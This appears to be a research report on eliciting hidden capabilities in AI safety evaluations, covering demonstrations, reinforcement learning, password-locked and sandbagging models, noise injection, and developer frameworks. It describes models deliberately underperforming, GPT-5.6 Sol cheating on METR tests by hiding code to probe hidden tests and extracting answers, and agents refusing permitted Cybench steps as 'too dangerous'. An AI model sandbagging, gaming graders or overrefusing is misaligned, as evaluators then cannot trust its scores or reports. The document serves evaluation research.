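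Demonstrations from a capable model can still make the trained model worse. *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (2025) reports that training a 12.7-billion-parameter model on reasoning from OpenAI's gpt-oss made it worse at programming. The developers suspect that the level of detail and structure in gpt-oss's reasoning didn't suit their model's own way of reasoning. *Weasel* (2026), a study of agents that use websites, reports that training reasoning models on reasoning from another source sometimes made them perform worse than before.

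Training on familiar reasoning can even help a model more than training on correct reasoning. *Shape of Thought* (2025) trained models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on reasoning that was written by a language model and always ended in a wrong answer. These models often improved more than models trained on correct human solutions. Much of the incorrect reasoning contained sound steps, and its wording was closer to what the models would have written themselves. Rewording the human solutions in a more familiar style also helped. Correctness still mattered, since performance fell steadily as the researchers added more errors.

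These findings complicate the results with Llama 7B, where weaker demonstrations gave lower scores. The best demonstration for a reasoning model may need to be both correct and close to the model's own style. An evaluator who compares only strong and weak demonstrators will miss the effect of style. It's also unclear how much disruption to expect from a single example, because the studies of style used larger sets of reasoning for training and so don't test the method that worked on Cedar and Oak.

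### When the reasoning is missing

When the demonstrator is a model with hidden reasoning, an evaluator may get only its final answer or visible explanation, and training a reasoning model on answers alone can damage its reasoning. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) reports that after ordinary fine-tuning on chemistry answers without reasoning, the tested model's written reasoning collapsed completely. Excluding parts of the text from the training objective preserved more of it, but at the end of training only 54% to 62% of its responses on the chemistry task contained valid reasoning. Even reasoning supplied by GPT-5-mini didn't fully fix the problem for another model, Olmo-3-7B.

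The final score may not show that training has damaged a model's reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained a model to decide when to intervene, using only the correct decisions. The model got better at deciding without reasoning, but its reasoning deteriorated, and prompts intended to restore the reasoning lowered performance further. As with the mathematics model in *What Broke & Why*, an evaluator who tested only with reasoning off would think the training had worked.

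One remedy is to have the model write the missing reasoning itself. *Weasel* shows the model the goal, the history, the current web page and the expert's next action, and asks for reasoning that would lead to that action. It then trains the model on this reasoning together with the expert's action. The reasoning is in a style familiar to the model, but a model that already knows the answer may not explain how to find it, which is the hard part.

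*Why2Speak* avoids that risk by training only on reasoning that the model produced without seeing the answer and that led to the correct decision. This preserved the model's reasoning but didn't improve on its starting performance or help with hard cases. The method can only use problems that the model gets right at least occasionally, while elicitation matters most on problems that the model seems to fail every time.

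### When nobody can write the demonstration

All these methods need a correct answer, or at least a correct action. Nobody had solved the conjectures in *FrontierMath Erdős* when Epoch AI ran the benchmark, so no demonstrations existed. Other research tasks have no single correct result to demonstrate. Greenblatt and colleagues expect fine-tuning to become unreliable when a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people who write its demonstrations. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* says that demonstrations may be infeasible for messy, open-ended tasks, and that outside testers don't always have permission to train a model.

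Password-locked models also probably make elicitation look easier than it is. Their training gives them a complete, strong way of answering that one example can switch on. A model that underperforms for an ordinary reason may have useful skills but no such ready-made behaviour. Greenblatt and colleagues say their results are less informative about these ordinary failures than about deliberate sandbagging. Even for sandbagging, Taylor and Bloom, who co-authored the auditing game, caution that abilities might be harder to elicit from a model with its own reasons to hide them than from a password-locked one. They also caution that their tests covered only tasks with clear correct answers.

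People can often recognise a solution they couldn't have written. Tests can check a program, and a proof checker can check a proof, even if no expert knew how to write either. In those cases, the evaluator can have the model generate attempts and train it on the ones that succeed. Greenblatt and colleagues found that this kind of reinforcement learning also often recovered hidden performance, though less reliably than good demonstrations did.

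## Reinforcement learning when answers can be checked

Reinforcement learning suits problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, because it needs a way to score attempts but no demonstrations. It also lets a reasoning model keep its own style, since the model learns from text it wrote itself. But training can only reinforce good attempts that the model makes, and on a long task it may not make any.

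### One training step

A common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). One training step has four parts:

1. The model makes a group of attempts at the same problem. DeepSeek's developers used 64, and some later teams use 16.
2. A grader scores each attempt, for example with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The algorithm compares each score with the average for the group.
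4. It adjusts the weights so that attempts above the average become more likely and attempts below it become less likely.

The comparison gives every attempt a number called its advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the score of attempt i, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's scores. If one attempt in 16 is right, the mean is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.24, so the correct attempt has an advantage of about 3.9 and each wrong one has about −0.26. If eight are right, the advantages are 1 and −1. A correct attempt is therefore reinforced more strongly when correct attempts are rare. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this as a bias of the method, because dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems that nearly every attempt gets right or wrong. Some later versions leave out the division.

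If all 16 attempts are wrong, every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) The problem contributes nothing to the update, even if some attempts came close. The same happens when all 16 are right, but by then the model has little to learn from that problem.

### When no attempt succeeds

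If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, a group of G attempts contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴳ:

| Success rate per attempt | Groups of 16 with a success | Groups of 64 with a success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 56% | 96% |
| 1% | 15% | 47% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 6.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 0.64% |

When a model succeeds on 5% of its attempts, more than half the groups of 16 attempts contain a correct answer that the algorithm can learn from. At a 0.1% success rate, about 98% of groups contain none, so the computing spent on them produces no update.

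Tasks with many steps are far more likely to fall into the bottom rows. Suppose a task requires 20 correct steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds on 12% of attempts, and 87% of its groups of 16 attempts contain at least one success. At 70% per step, it succeeds on 0.08% of attempts, and about 1.3% of its groups contain a success. On a four-option exam question, random guessing produces at least one correct answer in 99% of groups.

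Sampling more attempts helps only up to a point. A useful comparison on a problem requires at least one success and one failure. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) puts the expected number of attempts needed to get both at about 10 when the success rate is 10%. At 0.1%, the same calculation gives about 1,000.

Developers often discard such problems to save computing power. In *DAPO* (2025), a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University dropped every group in which all the attempts were right or all were wrong, and kept sampling until the batch was full. This raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on a mathematics competition from 42% to 50%. The step makes sense for a developer who wants a better model overall, but an evaluator may care most about the problems it discards. According to *POPE* (2026), training on problems that the model almost never solves stalls even with larger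 batches or longer runs, while the model keeps improving on the easy ones. The average score can therefore rise without any progress on the hard problems.

Training can also narrow exploration, the variety of attempts the model makes. In the ByteDance team's early runs, the attempts in some groups became nearly identical. One cause was a standard safeguard that limits how much each round of training can raise a token's probability, typically to 20% above its previous value. This limit has little effect on a token the model already picks 90% of the time, but a token with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2% in one round and would need over 20 rounds to reach 50%. The team raised the limit to 28%, which kept the attempts more varied.

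Token limits cause a different problem. If the grader counts an attempt that hits the limit as a failure, training may discourage sound reasoning just because it was long, which matters a lot for abilities that depend on a long chain of thought. When the ByteDance team ignored these attempts instead of penalising them, the competition score rose from 30% to 36%.

### Roger's addition experiment

An evaluator who sees no progress can't normally tell whether the model lacks the ability or never happened to show it. Roger (2023), in *Password-locked models*, set up a case where he knew which was true. He taught four open Pythia models, with 160 million, 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters, to add one-digit numbers by writing out the steps. For 2 + 3 + 1, the model would write (2 + 3) + 1 = 5 + 1 = 6.

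The training solutions for sums of two to six numbers were always correct. For sums of seven to ten numbers, they were correct only if the prompt contained a password, a sentence about having watched a film. Without the password, the solutions left out every number after the sixth. Half of the roughly 100,000 examples contained the password, so the models trained on both behaviours.

Roger then tried to recover the models' ability to solve the longer sums without using the password. He first fine-tuned each model on correct solutions to the short sums, then ran reinforcement learning on sums of all lengths. He chose the learning rate with a quick search, added a small penalty to keep the model close to its starting point, and otherwise used the default settings of a public software library.

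Accuracy without the password barely rose in any of the four runs. In the two smaller models, accuracy with the password remained much higher, so the hidden ability had survived the training but reinforcement learning had failed to elicit it. The two larger models showed catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages earlier abilities. Their results are harder to interpret because the hidden ability may also have been damaged. The larger models had also learned the longer sums less well to begin with, which Roger attributed to too little training or a poor learning rate.

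The models only had to stop dropping numbers, but they had learned this habit so consistently that they probably almost never wrote down the seventh number by chance. Training may even have strengthened the habit. If the digits included zero, a model could leave out a final zero and still get a seven-number sum right, and training would reward the omission.

Roger thought that more training time and expertise might solve this exact task, but he was confident that someone could build a similar-looking task that reinforcement learning would fail to learn without an absurd amount of random exploration. The four short runs on small models show that a training curve can stay flat even when the model already has the ability, though they can't establish how often this happens in practice.

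### Results depend on the starting policy

The 2024 study of password-locked models, which Roger co-wrote, tested reinforcement learning on more realistic tasks. The researchers scored each attempt 1 if it was correct and 0 if it was not, and used two main methods. In each of 50 rounds of expert iteration, the model wrote one solution to each of 640 problems, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the best 64. In each of 12 rounds of iterated direct preference optimisation (DPO), the model wrote two solutions to each of about 1,100 problems, and training favoured the better one of each pair.

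Both methods recovered most of the hidden performance at writing programs and explaining faulty code, as long as the model sometimes did well before training. Greenblatt and colleagues found that success depended strongly on how the locked model initially behaved without the password. When it produced random tokens, reinforcement learning had no good answers to reinforce.

Reinforcement learning worked less well on the competition problems from MATH. Without the password, the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which is very bad at these problems, so it rarely produced a solution worth reinforcing. The model certainly had the ability, because fine-tuning on a few worked solutions recovered most of it.

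Both methods struggle here because correct solutions are rare. If a model solves 10% of problems, a round of expert iteration yields 64 correct solutions on average, just enough to fill the training set. If it solves 1%, the round yields only about six, and the researchers' tie-breaking rule fills the other 58 places with randomly chosen wrong solutions. The model then mostly learns to imitate its own wrong solutions. DPO avoids this because it ignores pairs with equal scores, but at a success rate of 0.1%, only about two pairs in 1,100 would have different scores.

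Even the successful results may overstate how well reinforcement learning elicits hidden abilities. The weak model that supplied the starting policy had been trained to imitate the strong one, so its attempts at least resembled real solutions. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that models with naturally hidden abilities might not explore enough to produce any training signal. In April 2026, other researchers reported training models that resist elicitation by reinforcement learning.

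### Getting the first successes

Developers face the same problem whenever they train a model on tasks it can't yet do, and they have several ways to produce the first successes.

One approach is to give partial credit. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this on puzzles in which the model writes a program, in an unfamiliar language, that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. On one family of puzzles, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of the problems in 128 attempts each, and ordinary pass-or-fail training did not help. The team then scored each program by the share of test cases it passed. The model improved at first, but progress stopped after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of its programs fully correct.

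When the team switched back to pass-or-fail scoring from that point, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose sharply to nearly 100%. Those 450 steps included about 346,000 attempts, with 48 problems per step and 16 attempts at each. An evaluator who stopped at step 400 would have reported that reinforcement learning had failed. Sun and colleagues think the model discovered a strategy it couldn't previously carry out, so the training may have taught a new capability rather than elicited an existing one. The same method failed on a harder family of puzzles, where the share of tests passed rose slightly but no program passed them all.

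Partial credit helps only if failed attempts can earn different amounts of it. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, gave a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model a network with ten branches of ten points each, and asked for the path from the centre to a named end point. The model never succeeded. They then tried two methods meant to reward useful intermediate steps and one that encourages varied attempts, but all three failed.

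Their explanation resolves the apparent conflict with the robot puzzles. The two step-based methods judge a step by whether it makes eventual success more likely, which they estimate by having a model finish the task several times from that point. When every continuation fails, every step looks equally useless. A test case, by contrast, can pass even if the program as a whole is wrong. Prakash and Buvanesh also had stronger models judge the steps. This produced a signal, but the model being trained still scored zero and often ended up repeating characters. They suspect that the judging models behaved too differently from the model being trained.

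Adding easier problems worked much better. When the training data included an equal number of smaller networks, with five branches and five points per branch, the model eventually learned to solve the large networks through ordinary reinforcement learning. Networks that were too easy didn't help. The model learned to check two branches and stop if the easy examples had only two branches, and to look the answer up if their paths had only two points. A mixture of all these sizes also worked, so the trainer didn't have to know the right difficulty in advance.

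The easier problems also need to involve the skill that the target problems require. In the robot puzzles, the target family required spotting patterns. Practice at recognising patterns in the tape prepared the model for it, but practice on equally difficult puzzles that treated the tape as a number did not. An evaluator testing a dangerous ability may have trouble finding a suitable series of easier tasks, especially if nobody knows which skill the model lacks.

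Another option is a short phase of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned locked models on a few solutions from a model of intermediate strength, and found this very helpful for the reinforcement learning that followed. Fine-tuning on weak demonstrations alone had often left models far below their hidden performance, but here the demonstrations only had to raise the success rate enough for reinforcement learning to improve it further. It was best to stop the fine-tuning earlier than the model's accuracy on held-out problems suggested, perhaps because longer fine-tuning made its attempts less varied.

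Fine-tuning can also disrupt a reasoning model's own way of thinking, so some developers give hints instead. Baidu's *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes adding part of a solution sketch to hard questions during training, then revealing less of it as the model improves. In *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026), the model continues from the opening of a worked solution, and training reinforces only the part the model wrote. The method aims for a success rate near 50%, which earlier research had identified as the most useful level for learning. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) reports that using a fairly small set of correct solutions as openings in this way made it possible to train on problems the model rarely solved.

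These hints require someone to have solved at least some of the problems already. They can help an evaluator get more out of a few good solutions, but they are no use for something like the unsolved Erdős conjectures. Partial credit and easier problems don't have this limitation, although someone still has to design them.

### How a developer estimated the worst case

A company that releases a model's weights needs to know what an attacker could get out of the model by training it further. OpenAI tested this before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a skilled attacker who had at least a million dollars' worth of computing but lacked the means to build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system to make the model as capable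 as they could in biology and cybersecurity.

The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which cut its refusals to nearly zero without damaging its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser on specialist questions and tasks. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking challenges with a command line and a browser. They kept the hardest challenges for the final test and used a separate benchmark to decide when to stop training.

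Biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing. The trained model still scored below OpenAI's o3 on all but one of the company's biology benchmarks, and it led by one point on that one. On tests run with SecureBio, an outside non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

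In cybersecurity, the training achieved very little. Scores on the hardest challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. On simulated networks, where a model has to chain many actions together, neither version solved anything without hints. The training could not help by removing refusals, because the model had never refused these tasks. It failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused tools or gave up on promising approaches too soon.

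The team also tried other methods, none of which added more than four points. They fine-tuned the model on successful transcripts from a precursor of o3, then had gpt-oss reword the transcripts in case the unfamiliar style was the problem. They also had the model choose the best of several possible actions at each step. They extrapolated from repeated attempts to estimate that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the hardest set at least once. An attacker searching public code for weaknesses might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

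OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this training had not brought the model to the High level in either area, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Testing the model after such training is much stronger than prompting the released version, which scored zero on one of the biology benchmarks because it refused nearly every question.

How close it came to the true worst case is less clear. The small gain in cybersecurity could mean that the model's original training, which already included a lot of reinforcement learning, had brought out most of what it could do. It could also mean that 264 challenges were too few. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their harness basic. Better harnesses have greatly improved other models' scores on long tasks, and a harness can sometimes prevent failures such as wasted time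 and tool errors. The result is best read as the most that one well-equipped team achieved with a particular set of tools in 2025.

The team didn't give the rival open-weight models the same training, so those models' scores understate what an attacker could get from them. The comparison therefore probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to the existing risk.

### When nobody can check the answer

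When a task has no clear correct answer, reinforcement learning still needs a score, which usually comes from another model acting as a judge. Training may then teach the model to produce answers that the judge scores highly, whether or not they are good. When successes are rare, even a judge that accepts only a small fraction of wrong answers will give most of its rewards to failures, and training will make those failures more common.

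Greenblatt and colleagues saw a version of this when GPT-3.5 Turbo graded programs on how good they looked instead of whether they worked. The locked model improved faster at first, but its programs later got worse. In a second experiment, Roger trained models to write enthusiastic product reviews, with another model predicting the star rating. The trained models often settled on generic phrases such as "excellent product", which got top ratings. An evaluator who relied on the rating alone would have wrongly concluded that the models wrote excellent reviews.

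A judge is safer as a supplement to a real check. In *H²R* (2026), a method for mathematics, a correct answer with at least adequate reasoning earns a reward between 0.6 and 1.0, depending on how a judge rates the reasoning. The method still requires a known correct answer to compare with. For tasks outside programming, Sun and colleagues suggest detailed marking schemes, programs that check individual steps, proof checkers and simulations.

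Evaluators can also replace the task with a similar one that has a known answer. Nobody can automatically grade general skill at fixing laboratory procedures, so Wallace and colleagues had o3 insert mistakes into published protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them. The grader could check each answer against the known location of the mistake. After this training, gpt-oss still fell short of human experts at debugging protocols. It may have lacked the practical knowledge, or it may have learned to spot the kinds of mistakes o3 tends to insert, which may differ from those people make in a laboratory.

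## How to judge whether elicitation has gone far enough

Wallace and colleagues made small gains in gpt-oss's hacking performance, but it was unclear how close they had come to the model's limit. Any evaluator who stops searching for better elicitation methods has the same uncertainty. Hofstätter and colleagues note in *The Elicitation Game* that people have often elicited new abilities from models, sometimes long after release.

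### What a failed search shows

A failed search is reassuring only if it would probably have succeeded had there been something to find. Let q be the evaluator's initial probability that some available method would raise the score a lot, and s the probability that the search would find such a method if one existed. After a failed search, the probability that one exists is

q(1 − s) / (q(1 − s) + 1 − q)

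For an evaluator who starts at 50%:

| Chance of finding the method if it exists | Chance that it exists after the search fails |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 47% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 90% | 9% |
| 99% | 1% |

Nobody knows s for a new model, so the evaluator has to argue that it is high. Long effort with one method is weak support for that claim. Fifty straight failures at a task are still consistent with a success rate of almost 6%, and they don't show how other methods would perform. If scores stay flat as the token budget grows, more tokens won't help, but a better harness still might, as GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores showed.

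A second elicitation method helps most if it fails for different reasons than the first. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a capability, and each of two methods has a 60% chance of eliciting it if it exists. If the methods fail independently, both will miss an existing capability 16% of the time, so the evaluator's estimate should fall to 14% when neither method finds it. If whatever defeats one method also defeats the other, the estimate should fall only to 29%, the same as after trying only one method.

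The auditing game shows how much the choice of method matters. Taylor and colleagues gave the testers 160 person-hours to examine the five models without training them. The testers missed Cedar, one of the two password-locked models, and wrongly flagged all three models that had no hidden capabilities. Once the testers were allowed to train the models, training Cedar on a single demonstration was enough to expose it. More prompting would probably have achieved less than that short training run.

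Independent teams help for the same reason, provided they bring different ideas. Two teams that use the same public harness and token limit will probably miss the same capabilities.

The most direct way to estimate s is to run the whole procedure on models whose hidden ability the experimenters know. One demonstration restored both locked models in the auditing game, but two successes out of two put the 95% lower confidence limit on the method's success rate at only 22%. Ten out of ten would raise that limit to 74%. Even then, the estimate would apply only to models that underperform in much the same way as the locked ones.

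### Sorting the failures

A pass rate alone gives no indication of how much more a model could do with further engineering, as AISI staff argue in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*. The transcripts of failed runs can give some. In its elicitation guidance, METR (2024) divides failures into three types. Evaluators try to fix them on a development set of tasks, then measure the final score on a separate test set:

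| Type of failure | Example | On the development set | On the test set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spurious (one easy fix works for nearly all tasks) | A refusal, or a bug that cuts off the instructions | Fix every one | Fix and rerun, patch and continue, or count as a success |
| Trade-off (the fix may hurt other tasks) | Checking so carefully that the tokens run out | Fix the main ones, or decide to patch them | Leave as a failure, unless the evaluator chose to patch |
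| "Real" (no obvious fix) | Wrong reasoning about a difficult technical concept | Make an honest attempt | Leave as a failure |

METR offers some tests for whether a model's error is a spurious habit. An attentive person without specialist knowledge should be able to spot and correct the error, and it should recur, mostly in the same direction. If a model always underestimates how hard a task is, it probably has a habit that a little training would correct, but if it errs in both directions, it may simply have poor judgement.

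METR puts "real" in quotation marks because a better harness might still fix such failures. Its list of them includes difficulty using earlier information and difficulty fitting the state of a long task into the model's context. Two years later, OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's ARC-AGI-3 score with two memory settings. A failure that looks like a limit of the model may therefore become easy to fix while the model is still in use.

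Reading every transcript of a large evaluation is impractical. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) recommends reading some at random and choosing others deliberately. Good candidates include runs that hit a limit, tasks with very mixed results, and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. The paper also recommends reading successes that took suspiciously few steps, since the model may have found a shortcut.

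Dubois and colleagues give the example of a test on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, in which an agent attempted each challenge ten times. The score was unexpectedly low. When they read some of the transcripts, they found that the agent had sometimes declined important steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found a few refusals but missed others, because models refuse in many ways. They concluded that keywords couldn't measure how much refusals had lowered the score. A language model can read the transcripts instead, but people need to check its classifications.

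Transcript review works less well when a model's failures look like a real lack of capability. Cedar's developers had trained it to imitate a weaker model's next-token probabilities, so its mistakes looked like ones the weaker model would make. An evaluator would have classified many of them as "real" and stopped investigating.

### When to stop

Under METR's stopping rule, the evaluator can stop work on the development set after dealing with every spurious failure and every major type of failure. If new types keep appearing, the evaluator can stop after dealing with the spurious failures and the five most important causes of failure.

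The second option is a compromise to save labour. If new types of failure keep appearing, further work would probably raise the score, so an evaluator who stops there should allow a larger margin for later improvement. METR's *Autonomy evals guide* says that a small, experienced team can hopefully finish the process within a month, but that finding and correcting failures may take a lot of labour.

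Before publishing, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. METR doesn't ask them to prove that none exists, since another team might try a hundred strategies and find one that works within a week. An outside reviewer can read the test transcripts to check that each failure has an explanation and that the evaluators handled it according to the rules. METR also suggests letting another team try to beat the score afterwards. A developer that allowed this for several models would learn how far to trust its own declarations.

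The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls for a suitable baseline, a pilot study, a chosen type of analysis and precautions against test answers leaking into training. It also asks researchers to report the changes that failed as well as those that worked. This helps them decide when to stop, because successes alone can't show whether returns are shrinking. The institute describes elicitation as part science and part craft, and its checklist treats the more creative parts as evolving norms.

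METR called its recommendations informed guesses when it published them in March 2024, because it had not yet run a full evaluation using them or tested whether the three types of failure behave as expected. Evaluators still use them as a reference. NAAIMES (2026), an international best-practice document published in July, lists METR's example protocol among its sources for testing agents.

### Overstating what a model can do

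Elicitation can also push a score above the model's real ability. An evaluator who adjusts the harness after looking at the test tasks may fit it only to those tasks. Evaluators can detect this by using separate development and test sets, and METR treats a much higher score on the development set as a warning sign.

Picking the best of several runs or settings after seeing the results also inflates a score. The evaluator can prevent this by fixing the settings and the scoring rule beforehand. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for preregistering and reporting evaluations.

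Reviewing transcripts can bias a score if reviewers read only the failures. Suppose a faulty grader wrongly fails ten runs out of a hundred and wrongly passes another ten. Correcting only the failures would raise the score by ten points, although the original score was right. METR accepts some imbalance because it worries that a developer could lower an inconvenient score by calling successes spurious. It therefore recommends changing and rerunning a task only if there is a clear bug or if people now find the task significantly easier than before.

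A model may also get the answer without solving the task. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that agents with internet access can find solutions on websites that host a benchmark. If the tasks come from old software bugs, an agent may be able to look up the original fix. This can happen even with a benchmark that was published after the model's training ended.

Overestimating a model's capabilities can do harm even in a safety evaluation, because it can lead to needless restrictions, and a developer that has seen several false alarms may take the next one less seriously.

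### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of a leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on its usual software tasks, but could not get a usable measurement because the model cheated (METR, 2026). METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same harness. It counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer.

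The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Counting the attempts as failures treats Sol as unable to do those tasks honestly, though it may never have tried. Counting them as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do. Discarding them left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. It would also bias the result upwards if Sol cheated mainly when it was stuck, because it would have failed most of the discarded runs. The interval's upper end, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. The suite couldn't support such an estimate, since only five of its 228 tasks take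 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI also had to approve the published evaluation, but METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

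Evaluators would learn more about what Sol can do by closing the loopholes, stating the rules clearly and running the tasks again. Choosing one of the three rows wouldn't settle the question. METR thinks the harness's prompts and the wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats, which makes cheating partly a problem of elicitation. Breaking into a grader is also evidence of hacking skill, which evaluators of that skill would want to know about, but it is weak evidence of whether the model can build the requested software.

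### Adding noise to the weights

A check that needed neither demonstrations nor a good grader of long tasks would be very useful. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, proposed adding random numbers to a model's weights and running the test again. Noise should lower the score of a model that is already performing as well as it can. But if a model is concealing an ability, the noise may disrupt the concealment before it destroys the ability, and the score may rise.

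They tried about a hundred noise levels with five random patterns each. The improvement ratio is

best accuracy with noise / accuracy without noise

Across models and tests, the average ratio was 1.00 to 1.14 for models answering normally and 1.18 to 10.29 for models made to underperform by a prompt or a password lock. A simple classifier told the two groups apart with 96% accuracy. In one test, Mistral Large received a file with a warning that it would not be deployed if it did too well at mathematics. Its score dropped to 66.6%, but two noisy versions of it got all 30 problems right.

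Some of the largest ratios exaggerate the effect. The ratio of 10.29 came from a model instructed to answer science questions wrongly. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, its original score must have been below 10%, well under the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Noise that merely made its answers random would have more than doubled the score. The ratio also uses the best of several hundred noisy tests, so luck alone can push it above 1.

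In December 2025 Taylor and colleagues reported a follow-up on the auditing-game models, using a related way of adding noise. The ratio averaged 1.094 ± 0.116 on tasks where a model was hiding ability and 1.038 ± 0.076 where it was performing well. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.018), but the two sets of results overlap heavily. If they roughly follow bell curves with those spreads, a cut-off of 1.1 would catch about 48% of the hidden abilities and wrongly flag about 21% of the other cases.

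Taylor and colleagues still saw ratios of around 2 in models that were following a prompt to underperform, so the method may work mainly when concealment is fragile. That doesn't explain why Tice and colleagues got ratios of 3 and 5 from their own password-locked models. The follow-up used a larger base model and more careful imitation of a weak model, and either could explain the different results.

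Noise is particularly hard to use on long chains of reasoning. If it lowers the reliability of each step from 99% to 97%, success on a 100-step task falls from 37% to 5%, which could easily cancel any gain from disrupting the concealment. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may be weaker for more fragile abilities, and the many repeated runs take a lot of compute on long tasks. A large rise in the score still gives the evaluator a higher result to report. It doesn't prove deliberate concealment, because noise sometimes improves ordinary models too, just as training on one demonstration did. If the score doesn't rise, that is very weak evidence that nothing is hidden.

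### What developers' frameworks promise

An evaluator can stop searching once the search has covered what likely attackers could do, even if some methods remain untried. AISI's protocol distinguishes attackers by their skill at elicitation, knowledge of the subject and computing resources. Safety frameworks are the natural place for developers to turn such descriptions into commitments.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) promises evaluations that measure the "full extent" of a model's capabilities. Outsiders can't check that promise unless OpenAI also reports what access, money and time its testers had. If a model may be sandbagging, OpenAI plans either to find a way to elicit the ability or to use a conservative upper bound on the model's score. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* also quotes OpenAI as saying that it regards any one-time elicitation as a lower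 bound. A company that followed this principle strictly could never treat one low score as proof that a model is safe.

OpenAI's decision about Astra in August 2026 was consistent with that caution. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, citing its evaluations and expert judgement. If a rule requires stronger safeguards whenever such capabilities cannot be ruled out, uncertainty about elicitation counts in favour of those safeguards. The same uncertainty would count against them if the model had to demonstrate the capabilities first.

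Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is more specific about attackers than about tests. One of the biological and chemical threats it describes involves people with basic technical training. For novel weapons, it describes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. It also covers attackers who steal the model's weights, and its recommendations for automated research extend to leading states and malicious employees. These descriptions imply different evaluations. A test with ordinary prompts might represent people with basic training, but someone who stole the weights could fine-tune the model, so the evaluator should fine-tune it too.

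Anthropic says its policy can't yet specify in much detail, in advance, which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Instead, it asks for a "strong argument" that the risk is low, and it plans to seek outside reviews of its risk reports. It also separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it doesn't commit to follow alone. Leaving the evaluations open lets evaluators adopt better methods as they appear, but makes it harder for outsiders to object that a particular search was too small.

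Companies' safety commitments are often vague. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from established risk management. The median score was 18%, and the highest was 34%, for an earlier version of Anthropic's policy. Important decisions often depended on phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate". The scores measure written commitments, so a company's actual testing could be better or worse. The wording also matters legally, because California can fine large developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

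### Setting a safety margin

Stelling and colleagues argue that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. For elicitation, the margin has to cover any capability users could add to the same model before the next evaluation. A developer that tests again every three months can therefore use a smaller margin than one that tests only once.

A developer can use earlier models to set the margin. For each one, it compares the final score it obtained with the best score anyone later got from the same weights on the same tasks. If the new model resembles nine earlier ones, its gap has a one in ten chance of being the largest of the ten, so a margin equal to the largest past gap should be enough about nine times out of ten. But the new model may not resemble the earlier ones. If outside teams have only just started to work seriously on long agent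 tasks, the past gaps will be too small.

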